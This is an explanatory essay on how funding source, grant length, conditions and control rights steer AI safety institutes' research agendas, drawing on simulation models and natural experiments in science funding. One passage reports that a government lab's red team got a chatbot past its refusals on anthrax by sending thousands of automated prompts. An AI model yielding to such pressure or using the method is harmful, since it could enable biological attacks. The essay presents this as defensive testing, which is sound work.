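# How funding structure shapes the research agendas of AI safety institutes

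## What AI safety institutes are and how they are paid for

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harm can come from people misusing a system, for example to plan a cyberattack, or from the system acting in ways its makers never intended. Alignment research deals with unintended behaviour by looking for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds human oversight to that definition and cautions that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

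An AI safety institute is a public, academic or non-profit organisation that mainly researches or tests the safety of AI systems. Governments, AI companies and philanthropic donors fund these institutes, often jointly and for a few years at a time. Each institute has to choose a research agenda, which sets the questions it works on and how much effort it gives each one. The agenda is almost certainly linked to the funding, because someone has to pay for all of the research. It is harder to determine how strong the link is and which features of the funding produce it.

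Some safety work is basic research, which seeks general understanding without a near-term product or use in view. One example is a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on optimisers, the procedures that train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers little by little until it performs well. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach, and some of those may be misaligned. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might eventually steer training towards the solutions they want.

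Xander Davies, who leads a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, does applied research on whether the safeguards on current chatbots hold. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and when it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The companies learn of the results and try to fix the weaknesses.

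A funder can see a return on Davies's work within weeks but may wait years for one on Silverstein and Ganguli's, and any benefit from their work will go to every developer at once. This does not make testing less important. But researchers at CoRe Safe AI, a Carnegie Mellon University centre for conceptual work on AI safety, argue that a field that works only on today's systems risks losing sight of future problems.

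### Who does the work

Safety researchers work in government institutes, university centres, independent non-profits and AI companies. The best-known government body is Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has a budget of £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. The staff test models before and after release, and study alignment, how to control systems that may be somewhat misaligned, and how AI influences people's views. Few governments spend this much. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10m this year, The Star reported. In October 2026 the British Chancellor added £120m for testing, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan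 for AI* (2026).

One recent university centre is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which the state's governor launched in November 2026. It will link more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), donors led by the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda gave $30m and the State University of New York gave an initial $25m, in addition to operating and capital support from the state. The planned research subjects range from the mathematical limits of AI to hardware security.

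Resolution is an independent non-profit founded in June 2026 to do rigorous alignment research. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, has also been chief scientist of the British institute. Within weeks of Resolution's founding, when it had barely begun to hire, Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had committed $160m to it, nearly two years of the British institute's budget. Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that also pays for the Carnegie Mellon centre.

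AI companies also have safety teams, such as the one Anthropic funds. These teams are not safety institutes, because they belong to organisations that mainly build and sell AI, but the institutes compete with them for staff. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Figures for the company teams are harder to find. The Star gave budgets for the British and American government institutes, but neither a budget nor a headcount for the teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

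### The five parts of funding structure

A funding total such as £66m or $160m is little help in predicting what an institute will study. Funding structure has five parts: the source of the money, the length of the funding period, the conditions attached, the mix of sponsors, and who chooses the projects.

The source of funding matters because funders want different things from research. A government wants warning of threats to the public. An AI company gains most from findings it can use in its own products, while a donor may care about a problem because nobody else will pay to study it.

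The known funding terms are short. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered grants of one to two years. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists among the larger awards more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. When these fixed terms end, an institute must renew the funding, replace it or shrink. Public funding is also time-limited. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the British institute's £240m in the 2025 settlement came from a £2bn allocation for AI, which runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine.

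The conditions on a grant don't always concern the subject of research. Resolution will receive $108m of its grant as a base, and the other $52m depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions affect Resolution's growth but not its choice of problems. The chipmaker Nvidia, however, made a pledge in October 2026 that was tied to a subject. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will give $50m of computing a year for five years to British academic laboratories working on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The offer is less useful to laboratories that would rather study something else.

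Nvidia's gift also shows why companies pay part of the cost of research alongside a government, university or donor. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) traces how AI research has moved from universities to companies, which hold the data, computing power and engineers. Outside researchers who want to study the most advanced systems need something from those companies, which makes industry co-funding attractive. Companies can also contribute in kind. For a planned British laboratory on AI and biological threats, HM Treasury announced £100m of public money and up to £200m in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Sponsors can also pool their money in a fund from which one body awards grants, as in *The Alignment Project*.

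Control rights, the authority to decide which projects go ahead and by what methods, do not always belong to whoever provides the money. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so two people can decide whether a project happens. Ministers control the British institute's remit. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company can therefore block a line of testing that it did not fund.

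A hypothetical institute can illustrate the effect of one part of a funding structure on its own. It has ten researchers and receives £2m a year from a single government grant. The grant lasts six years, carries no conditions, and lets the director choose the projects. The director assigns seven researchers to predicting training outcomes, which should produce a result in about four years, and three to testing chatbot safeguards, which produces a report every few months.

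If the term is cut to two years and nothing else changes, the application for renewal is due after eighteen months. By then the three people on testing have finished several reports, while the other seven have finished nothing. A director who wants the institute to survive moves five of the seven to testing. Nobody in the government asked for this, but the director knows that the officials who will judge the renewal find finished reports easier to reward.

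### Agenda drift and justified change

Agenda drift is the gradual move of an institute's research away from its original questions and towards those its funders prefer. A change of agenda alone does not show drift, because good researchers also drop a question when somebody answers it or a more urgent one turns up. An institute that kept to its original questions after the facts had changed would be wasting its money.

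In practice, it is difficult to tell whether an institute's agenda changes because of new facts or because of its sponsor's wishes. In October 2026 the British government announced that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments have prepared for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write of headlines about agents hacking governments, so the institute had a real change to respond to. But the government that wanted the new work also funds the institute, and the announcement cannot show which of the two led to it.

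What would show it is a comparison with what the institute would have studied under other funding. Suppose the imaginary institute falls from 70% basic research to 20%. That looks like fifty points of drift. Suppose also that a similar institute, with long and unconditional money, falls from 70% to 50% over the same years, because its researchers have learned that safeguards are failing and want to help. The estimated effect of the funding is then the difference between the two falls:

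(70 − 20) − (70 − 50) = 30 percentage points.

The other twenty points would have gone anyway. All of this assumes that the second institute is comparable to the first, since no one can observe the same institute under both kinds of funding at once. The best available evidence comes from grants that funders award partly by lottery and from sudden changes in funding unrelated to the research. Comparisons of matched institutes with different sponsors are the next best. A list of sponsors beside a list of projects is weak evidence, and so is a before-and-after record of one institute.

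An unchanged agenda does not prove independence either. A grant written around the questions of 2024 can keep researchers working on them long after they would have preferred to move on. In that case, funding has shaped the agenda without causing it to drift.

### Selection and treatment

Funders can also change what a field studies without any researcher switching subject, through their choice of whom to fund. This is called a selection effect. Suppose a field has only two researchers, Ruth, who works on the theory of training, and Tom, who tests chatbots. A company that wants testing gives Tom a grant. If Ruth then runs out of money and leaves to teach, the only research left in the field is testing.

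Suppose instead that Tom already has a salary and the company offers the grant to Ruth, who accepts it and switches from theory to testing. This is a treatment effect, a change in what a researcher does because of the money they receive. A count of papers would be the same in both cases, with testing papers and no theory papers. Only someone who compared Ruth's work before and after the grant could tell which had happened.

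Coefficient Giving's recent grants may involve both selection and treatment effects. Resolution's founders had already set out to do rigorous alignment research when they received $160m, so that grant works largely by selection. The funder also gave an initial $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If it draws in people who would otherwise have stayed in mathematics, that is a treatment effect, which the donor plainly intends. Neither effect is corrupt in itself, but they call for different remedies when an agenda has become lopsided. Changing the terms of grants can help researchers who switched topics when they took the money, but those who never got a grant need another funder.

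### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

Evidence from the safety institutes cannot yet settle much of this. The British one is three years old, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Resolution and the New York centre both opened in 2026. The pressure ought to appear when grants come up for renewal, and a two-year grant from this year has not reached that point. The institutes also differ in country, size, staff and purpose, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of funding. Their agendas are partly hidden too. The British institute shares a good deal of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so a count of its publications would miss that work.

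Other sciences have a longer funding history than AI safety. In medicine, companies and public bodies have both paid for studies of the same treatments, so researchers can compare studies by sponsor. In engineering, governments and companies have jointly funded university centres for fixed terms, and some centres have continued after the government funding ended. Social media research is newer, but its researchers need data from the companies they study, much as AI safety testers need access to companies' models.

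None of these closely matches AI safety research. A drug company usually hopes for a particular answer about its drug, whereas a donor to alignment research may want a particular question studied without preferring any answer. People who have turned down very high pay to work on safety may also be harder to draw away from their subject than the average engineer. Findings from other fields can therefore show that a certain kind of funding can influence research, and how, but the size of the effect could be quite different in AI safety.

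## Models of how money steers research

A modeller specifies how researchers choose their work and how a sponsor chooses researchers, then changes one feature of the funding and calculates how the field would differ. This can show that a particular kind of steering is possible and under what conditions, but not how often it happens. Each of the models below fits some part of alignment research badly.

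### A sponsor that corrupts nobody

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts from a dispute among cardiologists in the late 1970s over drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests. Researchers who kept to the quicker method continued to receive funding, published a great deal, and rose to write the textbooks and sit on advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds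 of thousands.

Morganroth's views were the same before and after the companies began to pay him, so this was a selection effect. Holman and Bruner tested whether selection alone could mislead a whole field by building a simulation in which money cannot change anyone's mind.

Twenty scientists choose between two options. Option A, no treatment, succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time. In each round every scientist runs a batch of trials on whichever option she thinks better. She then revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. This much comes from an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Holman and Bruner added three features:

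- Scientists differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round.
- Their methods differ too. Each scientist has a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate, because people who test the same drug may count different things as success.
- There is a 2% chance in each round that one scientist leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, and a scientist who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be the one copied.

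The sponsor funds every scientist whose personal rate for the drug is more than three percentage points above the true rate (that is, above 48%). Funding adds a fixed number of trials to the scientist's output each round, and Holman and Bruner compared boosts of 0, 20 and 100 trials. Even the 20-trial boost made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and the 100-trial boost made it less likely still. The sponsor had no effect when all the scientists used the same method, because it then had nobody to select.

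An example with invented figures shows how the money works. Anna and Ben each run 60 trials of the drug per round. Anna has a strict definition of success and records it in 30% of her trials, while Ben has a loose one and records it in 60%. Together they find 18 + 36 = 54 successes in 120 trials. That is 45%, the true rate, and the drug looks worse than no treatment. The sponsor now pays Ben for 100 extra trials a round. He records 96 successes in 160 trials, and the pooled rate becomes

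(18 + 96) / (60 + 160) = 51.8%.

The drug now appears to work better than no treatment, although Anna and Ben have not changed their methods and have reported every result honestly. Suppose a third colleague then retires. The replacement's chance of learning Ben's method is 160/220, or 73%, compared with 50% without the sponsor. If she learns it from Ben, she also qualifies for the sponsor's money, and if her output matches his, the pooled rate rises to 55.3%.

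In a simulation by Holman and Bruner, a public agency meant to remedy the bias by funding scientists on merit made it worse. The agency supported anybody who ran more than 75 trials a round, and trials paid for by the sponsor counted towards that threshold. Suppose the sponsor pays Ben for only 20 extra trials, bringing him to 80. He now wins a public grant too, while Anna, with 60, gets nothing. If the public grant pays for another 20 trials, the pooled rate for the drug rises from 47.1% to 48.8%.

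The field did much better when the agency ignored sponsored trials when choosing whom to fund. Ben then counts as having run only 60 trials and does not qualify, so public grants go to people who would be productive without the sponsor. Their methods favor neither outcome on average, so their extra results dilute the sponsor's. The merit-based case is plausible, since many of the company-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

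The model's assumption of a single right answer fits alignment research least well. Its simulated scientists all ask whether A or B is better, and the sponsor wants them to get it wrong. An institute that tests chatbot safeguards and another that studies the theory of training are asking different questions, and both may be right. The part of the model that does apply is the training of newcomers. In a field as small as alignment, a group that can suddenly hire dozens of people will teach its own approach to a large share of the next generation, whatever its funder intended.

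### A sponsor that has to learn

In Holman and Bruner's model, the sponsor knows exactly which way each scientist's method leans. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that nobody has this information, not even the scientist, and that assuming it may be driving the result, since a sponsor that knows who will produce favourable findings can hardly fail. A real sponsor would have to judge scientists by their earlier results, but by the time those results exist the field has begun to form a view, which Holman and Bruner's model leaves out. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* also questions the remedy of having an agency ignore sponsored work, because the agency would have to know which work had a sponsor, and disclosures of financial interests have serious flaws.

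In one simulation, 100 scientists test a true hypothesis that a sponsor wants the field to reject. The average scientist's experiments confirm it 55% of the time, but the rate varies between scientists. Only scientists with funding run experiments. The sponsor doesn't know at first which scientists tend to get the results it wants, so it keeps a score for each one, raising it when a funded experiment turns out as hoped and lowering it otherwise. Half of its funding choices are random, because a sponsor that stuck with the first few lucky scientists would never find better ones. After each of the 400 rounds, all the scientists update their beliefs with the new results.

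Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had expected the effect to shrink, but the sponsor still disrupted the consensus. Where methods varied widely, the sponsor could lead the field to the false conclusion. Variety matters because the sponsor needs scientists whose experiments favor the false conclusion more often than not. If the rates at which scientists' experiments confirm the truth average 55% with a standard deviation of 2 points, fewer than one scientist in a hundred falls below 50%, and the sponsor has almost nobody to choose. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31 in a hundred fall below 50%, and their experiments confirm the truth only about 44% of the time. A sponsor that found those 31 and funded nobody else would steadily push the field toward the false conclusion.

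They then added a second funder that picks scientists at random. In the individual runs they plot with that funder alone, all the scientists ended up believing the true hypothesis. With both funders, agreement on the truth took longer and sometimes never came, but the sponsor needed a more varied field to win than it did alone. To continue the example, suppose the random funder pays 50 scientists, who confirm the truth 55% of the time. Pooled with the sponsor's 31, the rate is 50.6%, just over half. But if the scientists' rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the sponsor can find about 40 useful scientists with an average rate near 36%, and the pooled rate drops to 46%. Random funding protects the field by adding results that nobody chose for their direction, but a sponsor with enough sympathetic scientists can still outweigh them.

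I would not rely heavily on the details. The sponsor's learning rate is 1.05, when the normal range is zero to one, so its previous opinion of a scientist has almost no effect. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that this setting seemed to affect only how long the simulation took to settle, but they call for a fuller check. Their model also doesn't include a merit-based agency, so the claim that a lottery outperforms merit-based funding combines findings from two different simulations. They present random funding as worth exploring, usually with a quality check before the draw.

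The finding about variety has some support elsewhere. In *The Impact of Misinterpreted Evidence on Scientific Inquiry*, Michelini, Oso and colleagues (2026) simulated scientists who misread their data. When the distortion was severe, a field that kept rival theories under consideration was more likely to converge on a wrong one. This result doesn't justify making everyone use the same method, because the field would then have no protection if that method were bad.

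The second model assumes that the sponsor gets a clear verdict on each funded scientist every round, which is doubtful for alignment. A project on the theory of training may produce nothing for years, and experts may then disagree about what it found. The sponsor would then probably judge researchers by cruder signs, such as their topic, employer and earlier papers, so it might still select among them, but more by subject than by results.

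### Good research on another question

A sponsor can shape a research agenda by paying for correct answers to a different question. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) analyse how companies fund and share research that is accurate, and often very good, but misleads people on important matters. Coca-Cola, for instance, has funded extensive work on the link between obesity and sitting still.

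Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies shift researchers' attention from the design of products to the behaviour of users. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and other nudges that discourage people from sharing bad content. The paper relies on cases and does not measure how much research would otherwise have gone to product design. An AI company could similarly fund excellent studies of criminals who misuse chatbots and none on whether its models deceive their developers. The field would then know less about deception than it should, even if every study were sound.

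Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, simulated one form of industry influence, directing scientists to experiments that are unlikely to teach them much. This scenario is closer to the problem of research agendas than any contest between a good drug and a bad one. The model is less simplified than the Zollman family. Even under its very favourable assumptions about the scientists, industry influence was a plausible threat to their collective reasoning.

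### The theoretical case for random allocation

One defence of funding lotteries does not assume that sponsors are biased. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin represents a field as a landscape where each point is a possible project, similar projects lie close together, and height is the significance of what a project would find. A scientist who finishes one project proposes the most significant project next to it. A central agency chooses which proposals to fund. Scientists who win no funding leave the field, and newcomers with proposals scattered across the landscape replace them.

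Peer reviewers in this simulation can judge a proposal only if it resembles earlier work, so they keep sending scientists to hills the field has already found. A lottery sends some of them to unexplored ground. The best realistic policy, which Avin calls triage, awards half the grants by peer review and draws the other half by lot from proposals unlike anything done before. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) reports that triage did as well as an imaginary agency that knew the significance of every project in advance. However, Avin's *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* found that when the simulated field was small, information about the past led to slightly better choices than a random draw.

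Sakamoto doubts that the lottery itself explains Avin's result. In Avin's simulation, anyone who misses a grant is replaced by someone with an idea from a random part of the landscape. Real newcomers mostly train in existing laboratories and start close to their teachers' work. Sakamoto changed these assumptions and added baseline funding, a small and steady sum for every scientist. Peer review with baseline funding then beat peer review with a lottery in many situations. Baseline funding spreads support as evenly as a lottery does, and it lets scientists continue long projects after losing a competition. The best balance depended on how easily people from other disciplines could enter the field.

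Alignment research is fairly open to outsiders and much of it is unexplored, conditions that favour allocating some funding at random. But in the landscape model each project adds a known amount of significance when it ends, whereas the worth of an alignment result may stay unclear until much more capable models exist. That uncertainty weakens the case for choosing projects by review, but it also makes it hard to check whether a lottery did any better. Some funders have tried lotteries anyway, beginning with New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013.

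### Who gives the orders

Money can also buy control over people who already have jobs. Economists have long argued that governments must pay for basic research because a company cannot capture its full value. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) set that argument aside and ask whether universities would still have a purpose if firms could own every idea from the start. They conclude that universities would, because of control rights, the rights to decide what researchers work on.

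In this model, a line of research has several stages and yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which carries the idea to the next stage with probability p, or an alternative strategy, which does not advance it. She prefers the practical strategy with probability α, but neither she nor her employer knows which strategy she prefers until the work begins. If she has to do the work she likes less, she suffers a disutility of z. She could earn R in another occupation.

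A university lets a researcher choose her own strategy, so she will work there for a wage of R. A firm always assigns the practical strategy. She has a 1 − α chance of disliking it, so she asks the firm for R + (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay she would need to do work she dislikes.

Let W be the value of success at the current stage, which at the last stage is simply V. With one scientist, the expected payoffs are:

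Firm: pW − R − (1 − α)z

University: αpW − R

The firm's payoff minus the university's is

(1 − α)pW − (1 − α)z = (1 − α)(pW − z).

Since 1 − α is positive, only the sign of pW − z matters. Academic freedom is better when pW is less than z, and the firm is better when pW is greater. This agrees with Aghion and colleagues, who give pV > z as the firm's condition at the last stage and replace V with the value of continuing at earlier stages. Orders make a difference only when the scientist would have chosen the other strategy, and in those cases they gain pW and cost z.

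This example uses R = 20, z = 100 and V = 800, in any unit of money, with α = 0.6 and p = 0.5. The university pays 20 and the firm pays 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 60. The calculation starts with the product and works backwards, because the value of success at one stage is the best payoff available at the next.

| Stage | Value of success (W) | pW | Firm's payoff | University's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
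| 3 (last) | 800 | 400 | 340 | 220 |
| 2 | 340 | 170 | 110 | 82 |
| 1 | 110 | 55 | −5 | 13 |

At the first stage, pW is 55, below z, and the university does better. A firm would lose money at that stage, so it would never start the research, but it would be willing to take over from the second stage onward.

The wage gap in this example is much too large. Aghion and colleagues cite economist Scott Stern's study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which puts the real gap at about 20–30% of salary. A university can sustain a line of research one stage earlier than a firm only if αz is greater than R. With a 25% wage gap, that requires scientists to prefer the practical strategy more than 80% of the time, so the effect could be small. Aghion and colleagues answer that such data miss the people who would not work for a firm for any salary, and that firms must also pay for supervision. The staff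 of Britain's AI Security Institute who turned down pay packages worth millions may be such people, though they could have had reasons other than creative freedom.

A firm can also take over too soon. Aghion and colleagues work through an eight-stage example in which the employer decides how many scientists to hire. Under the best policy, the first three stages stay in the university and the whole line of research succeeds with probability 7.8%. If a firm buys the idea after one stage, the probability falls to 4.4%, because at the wages it pays, the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The size of the drop means little, since Aghion and colleagues set the university wage at zero to keep the example simple.

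In the model so far, a scientist who ignores the practical strategy achieves nothing. In the branching version, she may instead open new lines of research that are more basic and so far from a product that no firm would fund them at the wages it pays. The firm therefore forbids this work, however good it might be. A planner who valued both kinds of work would let a firm take over only if pW were greater than z + B, where B is the expected value of the new lines when scientists ignore the practical strategy. If B is 80 in the example above, the threshold at the second stage rises from 100 to 180. The practical work offers only 170, so the idea should stay in the university, where it is now worth 114, compared with 110 in the firm.

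Aghion and colleagues describe a firm that owns an idea with two uses, an applied project two stages from a payoff and a basic project five stages away. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one if scientists earn university wages, but lose money at the firm's higher wages. The firm then puts all its scientists on the applied project, even if nobody there dislikes basic research. For the same reason, a company that co-funds a safety group and picks its projects could keep the tests of current safeguards and drop work on the theory of training.

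Some firms do give up part of their control. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In an extension of the model, managers have to spend effort to learn enough to give orders, and this effort becomes more worthwhile as the research gets closer to a product. A scientist who has freedom early on can therefore expect to lose it later. Universities offer a promise of continued freedom that firms have no way to make.

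The model fits alignment research poorly because it assumes a marketable product. A reliable alignment method would benefit every developer, but a company that paid for it could sell only a fraction of its value. V is therefore small for the company, which will abandon early work even sooner than the model predicts. For a donor who counts the benefit to everybody, V is so large that pW can exceed z even at the earliest stages, and by the formula the donor should then direct the research. But the formula assumes that whoever directs the research knows which strategy is the practical one. In early alignment research people often disagree about this, so I think the case for leaving control with researchers is stronger than the inequality alone suggests.

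### Early failure and the fixed term

A researcher who must show a success when the grant comes up for renewal gains little from the freedom to choose a project. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how an employer should pay someone to try new methods. In each of the model's two periods, the researcher succeeds or fails using either a conventional method with a known success rate or a new one with an unknown rate. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one.

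Suppose the conventional method works 50% of the time. The new method is equally likely to be one that works 80% of the time or one that never works, so its expected rate at the start is 40%. If there is only one period, the researcher should use the conventional method. Over two periods the conventional method yields 1.0 successes on average. A researcher who tries the new method, keeps it after a success and returns to the old one after a failure can expect

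0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02.

With a third period, exploration averages 1.64 and the conventional method averages 1.5. The lessons from the first attempt are worth more when the researcher has more time left to use them.

The employer sees the results but not the method behind them. In the example, early success suggests that a researcher exploited a known method, since 50% of those who exploit succeed early, compared with 40% of those who explore. A bonus for early success would therefore favor those who exploit. Two successes in a row suggest exploration, since 32% of explorers achieve them, compared with 25% of those who exploit. Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success that lasts. It also pays a researcher who fails and then succeeds. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the cheapest contract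 also pays for early failure. It must still reward late success to discourage people from collecting the failure payment without working.

A series of short contracts gets an employer the same work for the same money as one long contract if the researcher only has to use the conventional method. When the employer wants the researcher to explore a new method, Manso proves that a series of short contracts always costs more, and that it cannot work at all if the new method takes too much extra effort. The threat of dismissal after an early failure helps if the researcher is tempted to be idle, but does harm if the temptation is to stick to the conventional method. Among people who joined the field because they worry about AI, the second temptation seems the more likely problem.

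A two-year grant that a funder renews based on early results is a short contract that punishes early failure. The model therefore predicts that institutes on such grants will favour work that reliably produces results, as the director of the imaginary institute did. But grant length is only part of the reason. A six-year grant with strict annual targets could discourage risky work just as much, and a two-year grant might do little harm if the funder had a record of renewing good projects that had failed. Studies of grant length have since tested parts of this prediction.

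Researchers also have to believe a promise to tolerate failure. Manso describes how Bank of America set up a team to test new services in 25 of its branches and gave it a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the first year's experiments failed. The team's leader said the team was still trying to win the bank over and feared that too many failures would count against it.

Manso assumes that success is recognisable when the period ends, but this is doubtful for alignment research. A method that works today may fail on a later model, perhaps after the grant has run out. A funder who wants to reward late success needs a test that distinguishes it from early promise. Until such a test exists, a longer grant gives researchers more time to explore but doesn't help the funder decide whom to renew.

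## Experiments and natural experiments on who pays and for how long

In 2004 the American government cut the defence research agency DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214m to $123m. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. That makes sense only if companies fund roughly the same research the government would have. Babina, He and colleagues open *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023) with this decision, then test what happens to researchers' work when federal money disappears.

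### Sudden cuts in narrow fields

American federal research money reaches universities through hundreds of programmes, each tied to a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. When an agency wants to raise one programme's budget, or runs short because Congress has reserved money for something else, it often takes the money from other programmes more or less arbitrarily. Babina and colleagues found 61 programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year, after two fairly steady years, and later recovered. The average cut roughly halved a programme's funding, and recovery took less than three years.

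Babina and colleagues then followed the people who had depended on these programmes. They took payroll records from 22 universities for 2001 to 2017, which cover everyone paid wages from a research grant, and linked them to tax records, patents and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. About 1,300 people had received more than half their funding from a programme that then lost its money, while another 16,700 relied on programmes that never had such a cut. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

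The two groups had followed similar paths before the cuts, which makes it less likely that the estimate is misleading because officials cut fields that were running out of ideas. Babina and colleagues also looked at patents and start-ups in the same fields across the whole economy and found no change after the cuts. Most of these patents and start-ups come from companies that depend little on federal grants.

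A brief dip in a programme did lasting damage to the people in it. Their federal funding fell by about 28% and stayed down. Their output changed as follows:

| Outcome, per person per year | Sample average | Change after a cut | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.302 | −0.047 | −15% |
| Basic papers | 0.085 | −0.022 | −26% |
| Applied papers | 0.165 | −0.005 (not significant) | −3% |
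| Papers that patents later cite | 0.043 | +0.012 | +29% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | +0.26 points | roughly doubled |
| Chance of starting or joining a new high-tech firm | 0.23% | −0.18 points | about −80% |

The fall in total papers is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for people in the same department, or on the same programme, having good and bad years together. The fall in basic papers remains significant in both cases. A paper counts as "basic" if it uses few terms from clinical research, which is a rough measure.

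Applied papers outnumber basic ones in the sample, so a 26% fall in basic papers would lower their share of the classified total only from about 34% to about 28%, based on the averages in the table. That is a real shift, though far from an abandonment of basic research, and it came from a cut that the researchers had not expected and could do little about.

### Where the replacement money came from

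Total funding fell by 14%, half as much as federal funding did, because researchers found money elsewhere. Private funding rose by 29% in fields where private funders were already active. Across all fields, it rose by 15%, which could be due to chance.

Of the three explanations Babina and colleagues consider for the change in output, ownership fits best. A company that pays for research usually wants to own the results, so they turn into patents and the researcher is less free to publish them or build a firm on them. If researchers simply had less money, they should have produced less of everything, but patents doubled. If private funders had pushed them towards applied work, start-ups should have increased too, because a high-tech start-up needs an applied idea, but they collapsed.

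The contracts support this. One agreement between New York University's medical school and a company gives the company all rights to the results, which become its confidential information. Federal grants generally come with no such contract. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed Google's original search algorithm as students on a federal grant, and could take it into their own firm partly because the government claimed no rights to it. Of the patents owned by companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research. Babina and colleagues would expect 1.6% by chance.

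Much of the effect is therefore on what happens to results after the research is done, and only the fall in basic papers directly concerns what people study. Grant length is unlikely to explain the difference between funders, because federal grants lasted 3.03 years on average and private ones 2.96. Grant size might explain some of it, since federal grants averaged $367,000 and private ones $216,000, and a researcher with less money may drop the more speculative projects regardless of the funder.

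In these data, "private" covers non-profits as well as companies. A donor that wants more basic research would count as private, although its effect on an agenda could be the opposite of a company's.

*The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same project, concentrated on the federal share of a researcher's funding. It used changes in programme budgets to isolate the part of that share that the researcher had not chosen. A higher federal share made people less likely to patent or to join an established company, and more likely to stay in academia or start a high-tech firm. A higher private share had the opposite effects. The agreement between the two papers adds only a little confidence, because they have the same authors and use grant records from the same number of universities.

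### Groups that mix their funders

Most safety institutes will have several funders, so research groups with mixed funding are a closer comparison. In *Money for Something*, Funk, Glennon and colleagues (2019) identified about 4,800 groups at 26 American research institutions by finding professors who were paid from the same grants. Around 70% of the groups got almost all their funding from the federal government, while about 20% got at least a quarter of it from other sources.

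Groups whose non-federal share of funding was ten percentage points higher had a 2.3-point higher chance of a patent two years later, against an average of 32%. But when Funk and colleagues followed the same group over time, a ten-point rise in its non-federal share was associated with an increase of only 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the period may have been too short to detect an effect, but the upper end of the margin of error is only about 0.8 points, well below 2.3. Most of the difference between groups therefore looks like a selection effect, in which non-federal funders chose groups that already patented or those groups sought out non-federal funders.

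This seems at odds with the doubling of patents after federal cuts. One possible explanation is that a group adding a company grant to federal funding it already has can refuse to give the company rights to its results more easily than a group that needs the company to replace lost funding. Neither paper tests this, but it would matter to an institute deciding whether to take company money before or after its government grant runs out.

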